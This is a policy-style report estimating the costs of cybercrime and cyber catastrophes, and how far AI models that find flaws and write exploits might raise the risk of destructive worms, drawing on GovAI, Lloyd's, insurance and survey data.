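Records from AI companies show what attackers ask AI to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 560 had used Anthropic's models to develop malicious software. Phishing activity fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the period, while work inside networks attackers had already entered became more common. According to theCUBE Research, however, Verizon's related analysis found that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in.

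The Anthropic sample is skewed towards software-based attacks. Four fifths of the accounts had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, and the study left out accounts whose activity investigators could not describe in enough detail. The sample may also miss attackers who only want a polished email, since they can get one from almost any model and the request may look harmless.

AI may have helped attackers most with long-running deceptions. North Korea places workers in foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the state and sometimes steal data. Insiders accounted for 6% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, and most of them were North Korean IT workers. They went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, against 14 days for all cases. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of these workers relied on its models to pass interviews and do the job, and seemed unable to write basic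 code or professional English without them. AI therefore lets the state use people who previously lacked the skills for these jobs.

### Does AI help deception as much as it helps flaw-finding?

So far, AI has probably helped attackers less with deceiving people than with finding software flaws. People skilled at finding flaws were scarce, and AI has made some of their work very cheap, as the discovery of Java4Shell showed. People who can write a persuasive email or make a convincing phone call were never as scarce. AI lets them work faster and in more languages, but the best evidence on quality shows that it only matches human experts.

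An AI model can also practice more easily on software than on people. It can try thousands of approaches on its own copy of a program without alerting the owners of the real systems, but it cannot rehearse on the actual help-desk worker it wants to deceive, and each failed call may put the company on guard.

The advantage could shrink or reverse. Companies can close a flaw permanently by installing a patch, but they must keep training new staff and checking callers. A model that could hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once would also remove the main limit on voice phishing, which is the caller's time. The lead in finding flaws has not yet produced a comparable rise in break-ins, because attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI has helped to find.

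### Ordinary breaches and the largest disasters

The rarest and largest disasters hardly affect counts like these. Moving one of Verizon's 19,905 breaches from one route to another would change each route's share by about 0.005 percentage points, even if that breach were a catastrophe. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used a flaw in Windows to spread in 2017, would barely change such a count if it treated each outbreak as one case.

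Insurance claims show that rare kinds of incidents can cause very large losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) examined about 38,000 paid American claims from 2019 to 2025. The study calls the data behind the company's breach reports "a sample of convenience". Half the losses in the claims were above $83,000, and the top 2.5% were above $5 million. Incidents in the software supply chain, where trouble in one product spreads to its users, made up 2% of claims, but the top 2.5% of their losses exceeded $100 million. The true amounts of these largest losses were higher, because the claims had reached the insurance limits. The category includes accidental faults as well as attacks, so it is evidence of how widely software failures can spread, not of what attackers prefer.

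By comparison, criminals who impersonated a business partner by email to redirect a payment typically stole around $55,000, and occasionally $10 million. The size of the invoice limits what they can steal at once. That limit doesn't apply when deception is the first step towards shutting down a company's systems, as at Marks & Spencer.

The attackers behind most breaches also differ from those most likely to attempt a disaster. Verizon found a financial motive in 98% of breaches at banks and insurers, but in 36% at utilities, which include power and water companies. Espionage was a motive in 71% of the breaches at utilities. Thieves choose whatever route is cheap and pays well. A state that wants a hidden presence in a power company may use a zero-day to get in, or place an employee there and wait.

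The intruders who stay longest are the most likely to be missing from Mandiant's percentages, which exclude every case whose entry route is unknown. Kutscher describes spies who target network devices that ordinary security software does not monitor, and who in some cases stay for almost 400 days. Many organisations keep activity records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion, the evidence of how the intruder got in is gone.

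## How much damage have cyberattacks done so far?

Cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year, mostly through many small cases. The worst single attacks have each cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, far less than a pandemic or a major war. That record is the main argument for ranking cyberattacks low among possible catastrophes.

### What cybercrime costs in a year

*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a GovAI study (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), reviewed 27 estimates and then made its own. It puts the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

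| Part of the cost | Yearly estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | $200 billion | A 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, scaled up to the world |
| Losses and clean-up costs of organisations | $200 billion | A 2025 British government survey of 2,180 businesses, scaled up to the world |
| Extra spending on defence | $100 billion | Half of the roughly $200 billion that the world spends on cybersecurity |

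In the British survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, and 16% of those had suffered real harm. Their worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures gives an average loss of about $726 for every business in the country. The researchers tripled that to allow for lesser incidents, then multiplied by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to add the public sector and by 32 to cover the world. This comes to almost $180 billion, which they report as $200 billion.

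They acknowledge that the tripling is a guess. The cost data came from fewer than 80 firms with 250 or more employees, so the survey could easily miss a loss the size of Marks & Spencer's. The estimate also leaves out lost sales, stolen designs, damaged reputations and deaths.

Complaints to the FBI offer a rough check. Victims, most of them American, reported losing $16.6 billion in 2024. Assuming other countries lose money in proportion to the size of their economies, the world total would be about $630 billion if these reports cover a tenth of actual losses, and about $70 billion if they cover nine tenths.

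Cybercrime Magazine's *The 25 Biggest Cyber Attacks In History* (2026) repeats a much larger figure, a projection of $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, or about a tenth of world output. Lukosiute and colleagues found no published method behind a similar figure of $9.5 trillion, and they note that security companies get publicity from large numbers.

RAND's three models from 2018 do have a method, but they estimate theoretical maximums, and RAND did not set out to measure actual yearly losses. Their totals are $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two add up what attackers could destroy if they succeeded everywhere, with no allowance for how likely that is. The $10.1 trillion model even treats a cornfield as exposed to cyberattack. The $22.5 trillion total starts from about 900 incidents serious enough to enter a commercial database, and assumes that every business in a sector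 loses the same share of its revenue as the recorded victim.

If cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, AI would add $1 billion by increasing it 0.2%, $10 billion by increasing it 2%, and $100 billion by increasing it 20%. Criminals could plausibly achieve the smaller increases just by using AI to run existing scams more efficiently. But nobody could detect such an increase in the data, because the uncertainty in the total is hundreds of times larger and AI may reduce losses elsewhere by improving defence.

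Increases like these would not meet California's definition of a catastrophe, which requires a single incident. They also have little to do with newly found flaws. The American survey mainly covered frauds such as goods that never arrive and misuse of bank cards. Criminals can commit these frauds without breaking into anything, although they often use data stolen in earlier breaches.

### The argument from past attacks

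In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, John Halstead, who later co-wrote GovAI's studies of cybercrime and worms, said his team took a relaxed view of the danger because the usual damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". He said the 2017 NotPetya worm was potentially the costliest attack ever, at $10 billion (the White House's estimate), and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions.

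NotPetya may not have been the most expensive cyberattack. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, lists 24 attacks since 1998 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Nine others on the list cost at least as much as NotPetya. But the data behind that ranking are poor. They come from 93 published estimates, many of them in popular articles that give no method, and Johansmeyer found only one estimate for ten of the attacks.

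Even if these estimates are right, the totals are small compared with losses from other disasters. *Surprising stats* (Johansmeyer, 2024), which has an earlier version of the list, puts the combined cost of 21 attacks at about $300 billion over 25 years, or $12 billion a year. Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) compares such losses with $635.8 billion from natural disasters in 2024 alone and about $100 billion of physical damage in the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. Covid-19 was far worse than either. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and the International Monetary Fund projected $13.8 trillion of lost output by the end of 2024.

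When everyday crime is included, cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, nearly as much as natural disasters did in 2024, though the cybercrime figure includes spending on prevention. Halstead's argument therefore holds for sudden, catastrophic cyberattacks but is much weaker for the ongoing costs of cybercrime.

Halstead's second reason for not being alarmed was that AI in 2025 could not carry out a complex attack. That reason no longer applied in 2026, with models such as Claude Mythos Preview and Astra, but the argument from past losses does not depend on it.

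### Known deaths

In June 2025, health officials publicly confirmed for the first time that a cyberattack had contributed to a death, according to Claims Journal (2025). A year earlier, criminals had used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reports that one patient died unexpectedly and that a long wait for a test result was one of several causes. The two worst-hit hospital groups cancelled more than 10,000 appointments.

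There is statistical evidence of other deaths. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, matched ransomware attacks on American hospitals with records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Patients already in hospital when an attack began were 34–38% more likely to die there, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). That means about four deaths per 100 patients instead of three. The researchers estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021 (SecureWorld, 2024).

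In an earlier version, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 attacks on 163 hospitals. They found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, and one of their two main comparisons was only marginally significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The count also omits everyone outside Medicare. Still, the estimate for all 74 attacks combined is close to the threshold California's law sets for a single incident, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

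The same researchers found that nearby hospitals took in most of the patients whom the attacked hospitals turned away, with no increase in deaths among the nearby hospitals' own patients. An attack on every hospital in a region would remove that protection. The past death toll is therefore a poor guide to how many people a simultaneous attack would kill, even if it used the same methods.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

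Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in the Transformer article that nobody has used AI in this way before, so "there isn't a database for it". Past losses come from a period when few people could find serious flaws and write exploits for them. If AI gives many more attackers those skills, large attacks could become more frequent, even if each one did no more damage than before.

Lack of skill is only part of the explanation, however. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes about $40 billion of damage over 26 years to states, the most skilled attackers. Criminals and amateurs must have caused most of the rest of the roughly $300 billion total. Columbia University's comparison shows that cyber catastrophes reached Ukraine's first-year damage only once, more than 20 years ago. Many computers then had weak defences and no automatic updates. Better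 defences are probably one reason later outbreaks cost less, and a large supply of unpatched flaws could undo some of that progress.

Averages can also mislead when a rare event would do most of the damage. Suppose a $1 trillion cyberattack happens once in 100 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024 is

0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.76,

so most 27-year periods would contain no such attack. Yet it would add $10 billion a year to average losses, almost as much as all the attacks on Johansmeyer's earlier list. Past experience does count against anything much more frequent. If such an attack had a one in ten chance each year, the odds of 27 years without one would be only 6%. Pandemics and world wars still have a stronger claim to a high ranking, because they have actually happened.

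Near misses don't appear in tables of losses. The XZ Utils back door, for example, did almost no damage because Andres Freund found it early. A fair comparison that counts near misses for cyberattacks would also count them for nuclear war and laboratory accidents, which would raise the estimated risks but might not change the ranking.

Growing dependence on shared suppliers is a more specific reason for concern. Ransomware stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025, affecting more than 5,000 British organisations. Risk & Insurance's *US Cyber Breach Costs Hit Record $10.2 Million* puts the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion. Surnow's *Who Pays?* notes that North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit the same year. Halstead's figure of hundreds of millions now looks low for the largest attacks, though both of these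 losses remain well below NotPetya's.

Surnow expects AI to multiply losses and to hurt small and foreign firms most, because they cannot get the best models for defence. Losses spread across many small firms would raise the yearly total but might not produce a larger single disaster.

### The CrowdStrike outage: a failure without an attacker

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), its software was built to take 20 inputs and the update supplied 21. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

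Withdrawing the faulty update did not restart the computers that had already crashed. Staff needed direct access to each one to repair it, according to Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*. CrowdStrike added automated repair methods three days later. More than 97% of the affected software was back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation.

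The insurance firm Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the CrowdStrike outage's direct loss to America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The worldwide total must have been higher. Parametrix estimated that the six airlines in the group lost an average of $143 million each, while all 130 manufacturers together lost $36 million. The difference suggests that the cost of an outage depends heavily on which machines fail and how long their owners can work without them.

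Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they monitored. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58% were working again within six hours, and 8% were down for more than two days. The study measured outages but did not track patient deaths.

A deliberate attack on the same machines would probably cost much more. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and wanted to help, and its update had not destroyed customers' data. An attacker could wipe or encrypt the data and interfere with repairs. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful attack forces a hospital to work without its usual systems, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million.

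But the outage left Apple and Linux computers working, along with more than 99% of Windows machines, and an attacker would face the same limits. To cause a much larger failure, they would need a flaw in something more widely used, or several flaws at once.

### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has modelled an extreme cyberattack with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, attackers hide malicious code in an update to software that financial firms use to confirm payments. The update reaches tens of thousands of networks, customers cannot pay for goods, and banks stop lending to each other. Lloyd's (2023) estimates that this would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, averaged across three levels of severity. The most severe version would cost $16 trillion.

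Lloyd's is inconsistent about whether its probabilities cover one year or five. It gives the three levels chances of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% over the next five years, but also calls them one-in-30-year, one-in-200-year and one-in-1,000-year events, which would make those chances annual. An event with a 3.32% chance in five years happens about once in 150 years. The expected loss of $140 billion therefore means either $28 billion or $140 billion a year.

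Neither number is a forecast. The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* points out that the scenario requires several unprecedented attacks on independent systems to succeed together. The British government's worst case involves a single network, and the government gives even that only a "remote chance". Lloyd’s *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that most payment firms run their own software and may share few weak points. Johansmeyer doubts such extreme predictions because they extrapolate too far from too little data.

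Loss estimates also depend heavily on the choice of scenario. Lloyd's (2017) put the loss from an attack on a cloud provider at $53 billion, about the same as a major hurricane. The 2023 scenario costs 66 times as much, mainly because it describes a different disaster.

Lloyd's has published similar scenarios for a pandemic (2024) and for a war that disrupts world trade (2024). All of these scenarios measure lost output over five years, which makes them easier to compare.

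| Scenario | Average loss | Least severe version | Most severe version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on payments | $3.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $16 trillion |
| Pandemic | $13.6 trillion | $7.3 trillion | $41.7 trillion |
| War | $14.5 trillion | $7.8 trillion | $50 trillion |

Even in this model, which was built to show how bad a cyberattack could be, the average cyberattack ranks third, costing about a quarter as much as the other disasters. Counting only lost output probably understates the harm from the pandemic and the war more than the harm from the cyberattack, because they would also kill large numbers of people.

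### What insurance does and does not reveal

Cyber insurance prices are weak evidence about extreme losses, even though insurers have money at stake, because policies cover so little of the possible damage. Customers worldwide paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance in 2022. The payments scenario alone would cost an average of $28 billion a year on the lower reading of Lloyd's probabilities, so premiums clearly do not cover that risk in full.

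Insurers may think the scenario is much less likely than Lloyd's suggests, but they also would not have to pay for most of the losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of the big companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, partly because policies had low limits. *Fortune 500 Firms To See $5.4 Billion In CrowdStrike Losses* (Cohn, 2024) reports that the insurer Beazley did not change its profitability guidance afterwards. Yet Cybersecurity Dive cites an estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, which could be the largest single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance.

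Policy exclusions further reduce what insurers pay. After NotPetya, the food company Mondelez fought its insurer, Zurich, for years over a $100 million claim before they settled in 2022. Lloyd's then led a controversial revision of the clauses that exclude acts of war. Insurers dislike any loss that could hit many customers at once, because premiums from unaffected customers cannot cover it. Their caution is good evidence that cyber losses can be widespread, but not of how likely an extreme loss is.

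### Can people undo the damage?

Johansmeyer argues that losses have been modest because people can reverse much of the damage. They can restore data from backups and reinstall software, often without rebuilding anything. Johansmeyer contrasts this with Hurricane Ida in 2021, after which repair crews had to fix tens of thousands of separate physical faults and sometimes clear debris to reach them. The CrowdStrike recovery fits this explanation, as does the recovery of the attacked American hospitals, where patient numbers returned to normal within three weeks.

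His 2024 article in War on the Rocks went further, arguing that natural catastrophes will always be worse than cyber ones. "Always" is too strong, because backups help only if the attacker has not destroyed them, and some cyberattacks can damage physical equipment. Some harm also cannot be undone, such as the death of a patient waiting for a blood test, or China's theft of security-clearance files from the US government in 2015. Trust may also stay low after systems are repaired, particularly if people stop believing bank or medical records. Lukosiute and colleagues list lost trust among the costs they did not try to measure.

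Recovery also takes money and skilled staff. In *Bad decisions have consequences*, Johansmeyer (2025) warns that natural disasters could use up the insurance capital that helps pay for repairs after cyberattacks. The supply of technicians is also limited. If an attack disabled a tenth of the world's Windows machines, technicians would have more than ten times as many to repair as they did in July 2024, possibly with no working backups and with the attacker still inside the network.

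## For which catastrophes is finding a software flaw the hardest step?

Finding a software flaw is most likely to be the hardest step in releasing a worm that destroys data on computers around the world. In their July 2026 GovAI study, Halstead and Righetti argue that an elite exploit is much harder to make than everything else such an attack requires, and that many people would launch an attack like this if they could. If they are right, AI that supplies elite exploits removes the main reason these attacks have been rare.

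The argument covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. It leaves out worms that spy or sabotage equipment, and all hacking that doesn't need a worm. A long list of AI-found flaws is also not enough to build a worm, because somebody still has to write the exploit.

### The leak of 2017

By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) had a Windows exploit called EternalBlue. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code, and the agency used the exploit for spying for at least five years. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. In early 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, along with other NSA tools.

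WannaCry struck four weeks later, on 12 May. North Korea had built it, apparently to collect ransoms. It infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours before a security researcher found a way to stop most of the damage. NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it also hit companies in other countries, including the shipping firm Maersk and some companies in Russia. By one estimate it infected about 670,000 machines. Both worms used a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, on computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

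Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. The earlier version of Johansmeyer's list of costly attacks, which ends in 2023, includes 17 worms. Fifteen appeared between 1999 and 2008, none from 2009 to 2016, two in 2017 within eleven weeks of the leak, and none from 2018 to 2023.

In the early 2000s, a single hacker could cause a large outbreak. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 infected about 50 million computers, and researchers later estimated that it took one person two weeks of work. Microsoft responded to such worms with better email filters and regular updates. After it changed the default update settings in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Large worms became too hard for lone hackers to make, and the next two appeared only after someone released a spy agency's tools.

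This has two possible explanations, and both imply that elite exploits were scarce, even for states. North Korea and Russia may have been unable to make such exploits themselves, or they may have been saving the ones they had for espionage, because a conspicuous attack would reveal them and let defenders patch the flaws. EternalBlue was free, and it would soon lose its value anyway because the patch was already out. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably make its own exploits and North Korea probably could not.

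The same history contains the best evidence against the theory. The leak gave EternalBlue to everyone, including perhaps a million hobbyists, yet only people working for governments turned it into hugely destructive worms, and North Korea's version was full of errors. An unknown author released a third worm, EternalRocks, which used seven of the leaked tools, but it destroyed nothing and the author soon shut it down. Halstead and Righetti accept that the remaining work takes real skill. They add that lone hackers had only a few months before most people installed the patch, so the hackers' failure in 2017 does not prove that they would fail if they had a year.

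### What the market for exploits shows

Prices are a second source of evidence. Brokers who resell exploits to governments offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, while the part of a worm that encrypts or wipes files sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing an elite exploit costs $100,000 to $1 million, based on a year's work by one to five NSA employees. There are so many ordinary hackers that if they could develop elite exploits, the supply would be huge and the price would collapse. This is a good argument about the years before 2026. A sharp fall in broker prices would be early evidence that AI had made elite exploits common.

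Known attacks also support this. The researchers used an AI model to help review 287 zero-days from Google's list of those used in attacks. They found four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. Most came from governments and spyware companies, and none came from a hobbyist or an ordinary professional hacker. Nobody outside the project has checked this analysis, and the best exploits may stay secret for years, as EternalBlue did.

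### What the worms cost, and what a worse one might cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of NotPetya's cost that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) counted $1.8 billion in reported losses at eight large firms outside Ukraine that the worm hit directly. They then compared those firms' customers with similar unaffected companies and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion. The total was $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

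This figure could be too low or too high. It omits governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had three quarters of the infections. But it includes sales that victims lost to competitors, which aren't a loss to the world as a whole. A cruder method gives only $2.6 billion. It starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost his country 0.5% of its annual output, then uses infections and income to estimate the losses in other countries. Halstead and Righetti give the academic estimate more weight and settle on roughly $10 billion.

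Their range for WannaCry's cost, $1 billion to $4 billion, is much less reliable. They get the top figure by multiplying WannaCry's 230,000 infections by NotPetya's estimated cost of $17,000 per computer. They regard this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. They get the bottom figure from an estimate that the worm cost English hospitals £6 million, which they scale up to the world using assumptions they call highly subjective. In a footnote, they also scale up two estimates of the health service's losses according to its budget, and get results from $4.4 billion to $68 billion.

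They suggest that these two worms may have been the costliest cyberattacks ever. That means rejecting the much larger figures for older worms on Johansmeyer's list, many of which came from mi2g, a consultancy that never published its method. By mi2g's figures, damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey the FBI helped run found a 1.6-fold increase. The older figures do look badly inflated, but WannaCry's place near the top is still doubtful, since the Change Healthcare attack of 2024 cost one company about $3.1 billion.

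Both worms could have done far more harm. Halstead and Righetti compared several rough methods of estimating the harm from a worst case in 2017.

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Assume WannaCry had kept spreading at its initial speed for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply Ukraine's claimed loss of 0.5% of output to the whole world | $408 billion |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers, the share reportedly destroyed in Ukraine | $25 billion |
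| Use three scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019 for a global ransomware worm | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third figure contains an error. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, which would cost $50 billion at the study's price of $500 each. Correcting this does not change the overall conclusion.

The trillions in the first row are not believable. An outbreak slows as it runs out of new machines to infect and as people disconnect their computers. Damage also does not rise in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have stopped work. The Lloyd's scenarios allow for some of this and assume that tens of millions of machines are infected, rather than hundreds of millions. Halstead and Righetti therefore settle on a worst case of about $100 billion in 2017. For a worm today they use a rough upper limit of $150 billion,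 since defences have improved.

A worm that caused $10 billion in damage would exceed the $1 billion figure in California's law. But even one that caused $150 billion would fall short of the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI requires for severe harm. A worm that shut down many hospitals at once might still count as severe harm because of the number of deaths, which these estimates leave out.

### Who could launch a worm, and who would want to?

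To turn this into a yearly risk, Halstead and Righetti use the five levels of operational capacity, from hobbyists to the leading cyber powers. For each level they multiply the chance that such an attacker can build the worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it. If p₁ to p₅ are the five results, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

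Multiplying this probability by the damage from a typical attack gives the expected loss from the first major worm. The estimate leaves out later worms because the first might frighten people into improving their security, or might inspire imitators.

The table gives the researchers' own central estimates of willingness and the median answers from their survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. The last column shows the lowest and highest of the three groups' estimates of the chance that an attacker at that level could make an elite exploit within a year, without further progress in AI.

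| Attacker | Willing: researchers | Willing: experts | Willing: forecasters | Able to make an elite exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% | about 0% |
| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% | 0–0.5% |
| Team of ten | 4% | 60% | 90% | 1–25% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% | 27–70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% | 94–95% |

The main reason to worry about AI-made exploits is that AI could enable people who are willing to release a worm to make one. Most of them can't do so now, and most people with the skill to make a worm have better uses for that skill.

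Skilled attackers have good reasons to hold back. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million computers in 2008, barely used it because it had attracted too much attention. The payment addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, far less than the $1.5 billion that North Korea stole from Bybit in 2025. NotPetya damaged Russia's own economy. Lone hackers have often been less cautious, and some seem to have released worms just to prove their skill.

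Willingness falls with skill in the table largely because there are so few highly skilled attackers, so the pattern doesn't show that an individual hacker is more reckless than a state. The question was whether at least one attacker at each level would be willing, and there are at least 10,000 lone professionals but only about five leading cyber powers. If each acts independently, an 85% chance that at least one of 10,000 hackers is willing means a chance of about 0.02% for each hacker. A 3% chance that at least one of five states is willing means about 0.6% for each state, which is some thirty times higher.

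The groups disagree most about organised teams of ten, such as criminal gangs. Halstead and Righetti put the chance at 4% because no such team is known to have released a worm that it expected to cause national or global destruction, although many probably had the skill. The median forecaster put it at 90%. This level also includes terrorist groups, so the chance depends heavily on whether one of them would acquire the skill and choose to use a worm.

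Even before accounting for AI, putting each group's median estimates into the formula gives very different yearly chances of a major worm, about 4% for the two researchers, 26% for the forecasters and 38% for the experts. There were two such worms between 2009 and 2025, which suggests a yearly chance of about 13%. Combining medians is crude, but it shows that the experts see a large danger from states that already have the exploits they need. AI-found flaws would add proportionally less to that danger.

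### What happens if AI supplies the exploit?

Halstead and Righetti then imagine a trial in which the best AI lets a quarter of lone professional hackers find flaws and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. In this scenario, anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.

How much this raises the risk depends on whether the AI also helps with the rest of the worm. The researchers give a lone professional only an 8% chance of completing that part within a year, even with the exploit in hand. Using their figures, the yearly chance of an attack from this group would be

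0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.017, or 1.7%.

If the same AI could also do the remaining work, the chance would be 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21%. The exploit is therefore the first bottleneck for these hackers, followed closely by the remaining work. Halstead and Righetti expect that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the other programming as well, so the higher figure is more relevant.

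Even 21% may be too low, because the model treats all attackers at one level as equally capable. If a quarter of hackers can write an exploit, the model gives the whole group a one-in-four chance of being able to, even though a quarter of 10,000 hackers is 2,500 people. Suppose 20 lone professionals are willing to release a worm, and each independently has a 2% chance of being able to build it (0.25 × 0.08). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If AI also removes the second bottleneck, success is almost certain. With only two willing hackers and the second bottleneck in place, the chance is 4%. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of willing people, which the survey did not ask for. Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

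The model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from the same AI, which tends to make it overstate the risk. Any benefit to defenders would depend on how quickly people install patches.

### What the survey found

The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey. Thirteen forecasters and eight experts took part in July and August 2025. In December 2025 and January 2026, 13 forecasters but only four experts answered a second round. All of them replied before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

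Halstead and Righetti conclude from the answers about ability and willingness that the imagined advance would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first major worm. They also asked people to estimate the 2026 risk directly, with and without the advance.

| Median answer for 2026 | Without the advance | With the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: experts | about 12% | 41% |
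| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage: forecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms: forecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples in both groups. Expected damage rises three- to fivefold based on these medians, and the researchers give an overall range of two- to fivefold.

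The dollar totals are less reliable than the ratios. Worms have cost on the order of $1 billion a year since 2009, a tenth or less of what respondents gave as the starting point, and Halstead and Righetti themselves find those starting points implausible. If the historical $1 billion rose two- to fivefold, worms would cost an extra $1 billion to $4 billion a year, which would add less than 1% to the world's total cybercrime cost of about $500 billion. Worms' average cost is small compared with that of everyday fraud, so the case for ranking them high depends on the chance of a single enormous shock.

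The agreement between the groups is also weaker support than it seems. Participants first read a 16-page version of the researchers' argument, without their estimates, and some of the experts had commented on drafts. Where the evidence on middle-ranking attackers was thin, Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates of ability towards the survey results, which partly explains the later similarity. The experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and only four took part in the second round, so one changed answer could shift a median considerably. The respondents may still be right that elite exploits are the bottleneck, but the history of 2017 is better evidence for that than their survey answers.

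### Would safeguards or early access help?

The first round of the survey also compared two policies with releasing the model openly. Under the first, companies keep the model on their own servers, train it to refuse requests for exploits and block the tricks people use to get around the refusals. Under the second, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before it is released for anyone to download.

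The median expert and the median forecaster both thought each policy would reduce the chance of a $10 billion worm. But individual answers varied widely, and some respondents expected little effect. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which policy was better.

Respondents thought that safeguards would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals, while stronger groups could get around them or steal the model. Some worried that a group with a stolen copy would sell exploits to others. The value of safeguards therefore depends on who is most likely to launch a worm. Safeguards would remove much of the danger if it comes mostly from lone hackers, as the willingness estimates of Halstead and Righetti suggest, but would leave a large part of it if the experts are right that states are fairly willing.

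Several respondents doubted that four months of early access would be enough to fix everything the model found. Others pointed out that attackers could keep using the model for years after its open release. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives partners early access to a model, but the company has not promised to publish it afterwards. The partners' head start lasts until someone else releases an equally good model.

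### Has AI reached this level?

In the study's summary, the median expert expects AI to reach the imagined level in 2031 and the median forecaster expects it in 2029. (Both dates are a year later in the main text.) Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative, and a comparison of two Anthropic models shows why. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic asked it to write exploits for flaws in Firefox. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

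When Halstead and Righetti finished their study in mid-2026, they knew of no single AI-made exploit that met their whole definition of elite. Mythos Preview had come close with one that took full control of computers running FreeBSD, but too few machines use that system for the exploit to qualify. Halstead and Righetti also noted that Anthropic's experts had got these results with very large computing budgets, whereas the study's scenario is about moderately skilled hackers.

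Later models have weakened that second reservation. OpenAI's Astra needs no person to guide it through each step, so a hacker with unrestricted access would need much less skill. Astra probably meets the technical part of the test. The scenario also requires that people can use the model without safeguards, which the companies still partly control. Anthropic, for instance, released Fable, a public version of Mythos, only with strong protections against misuse in hacking.

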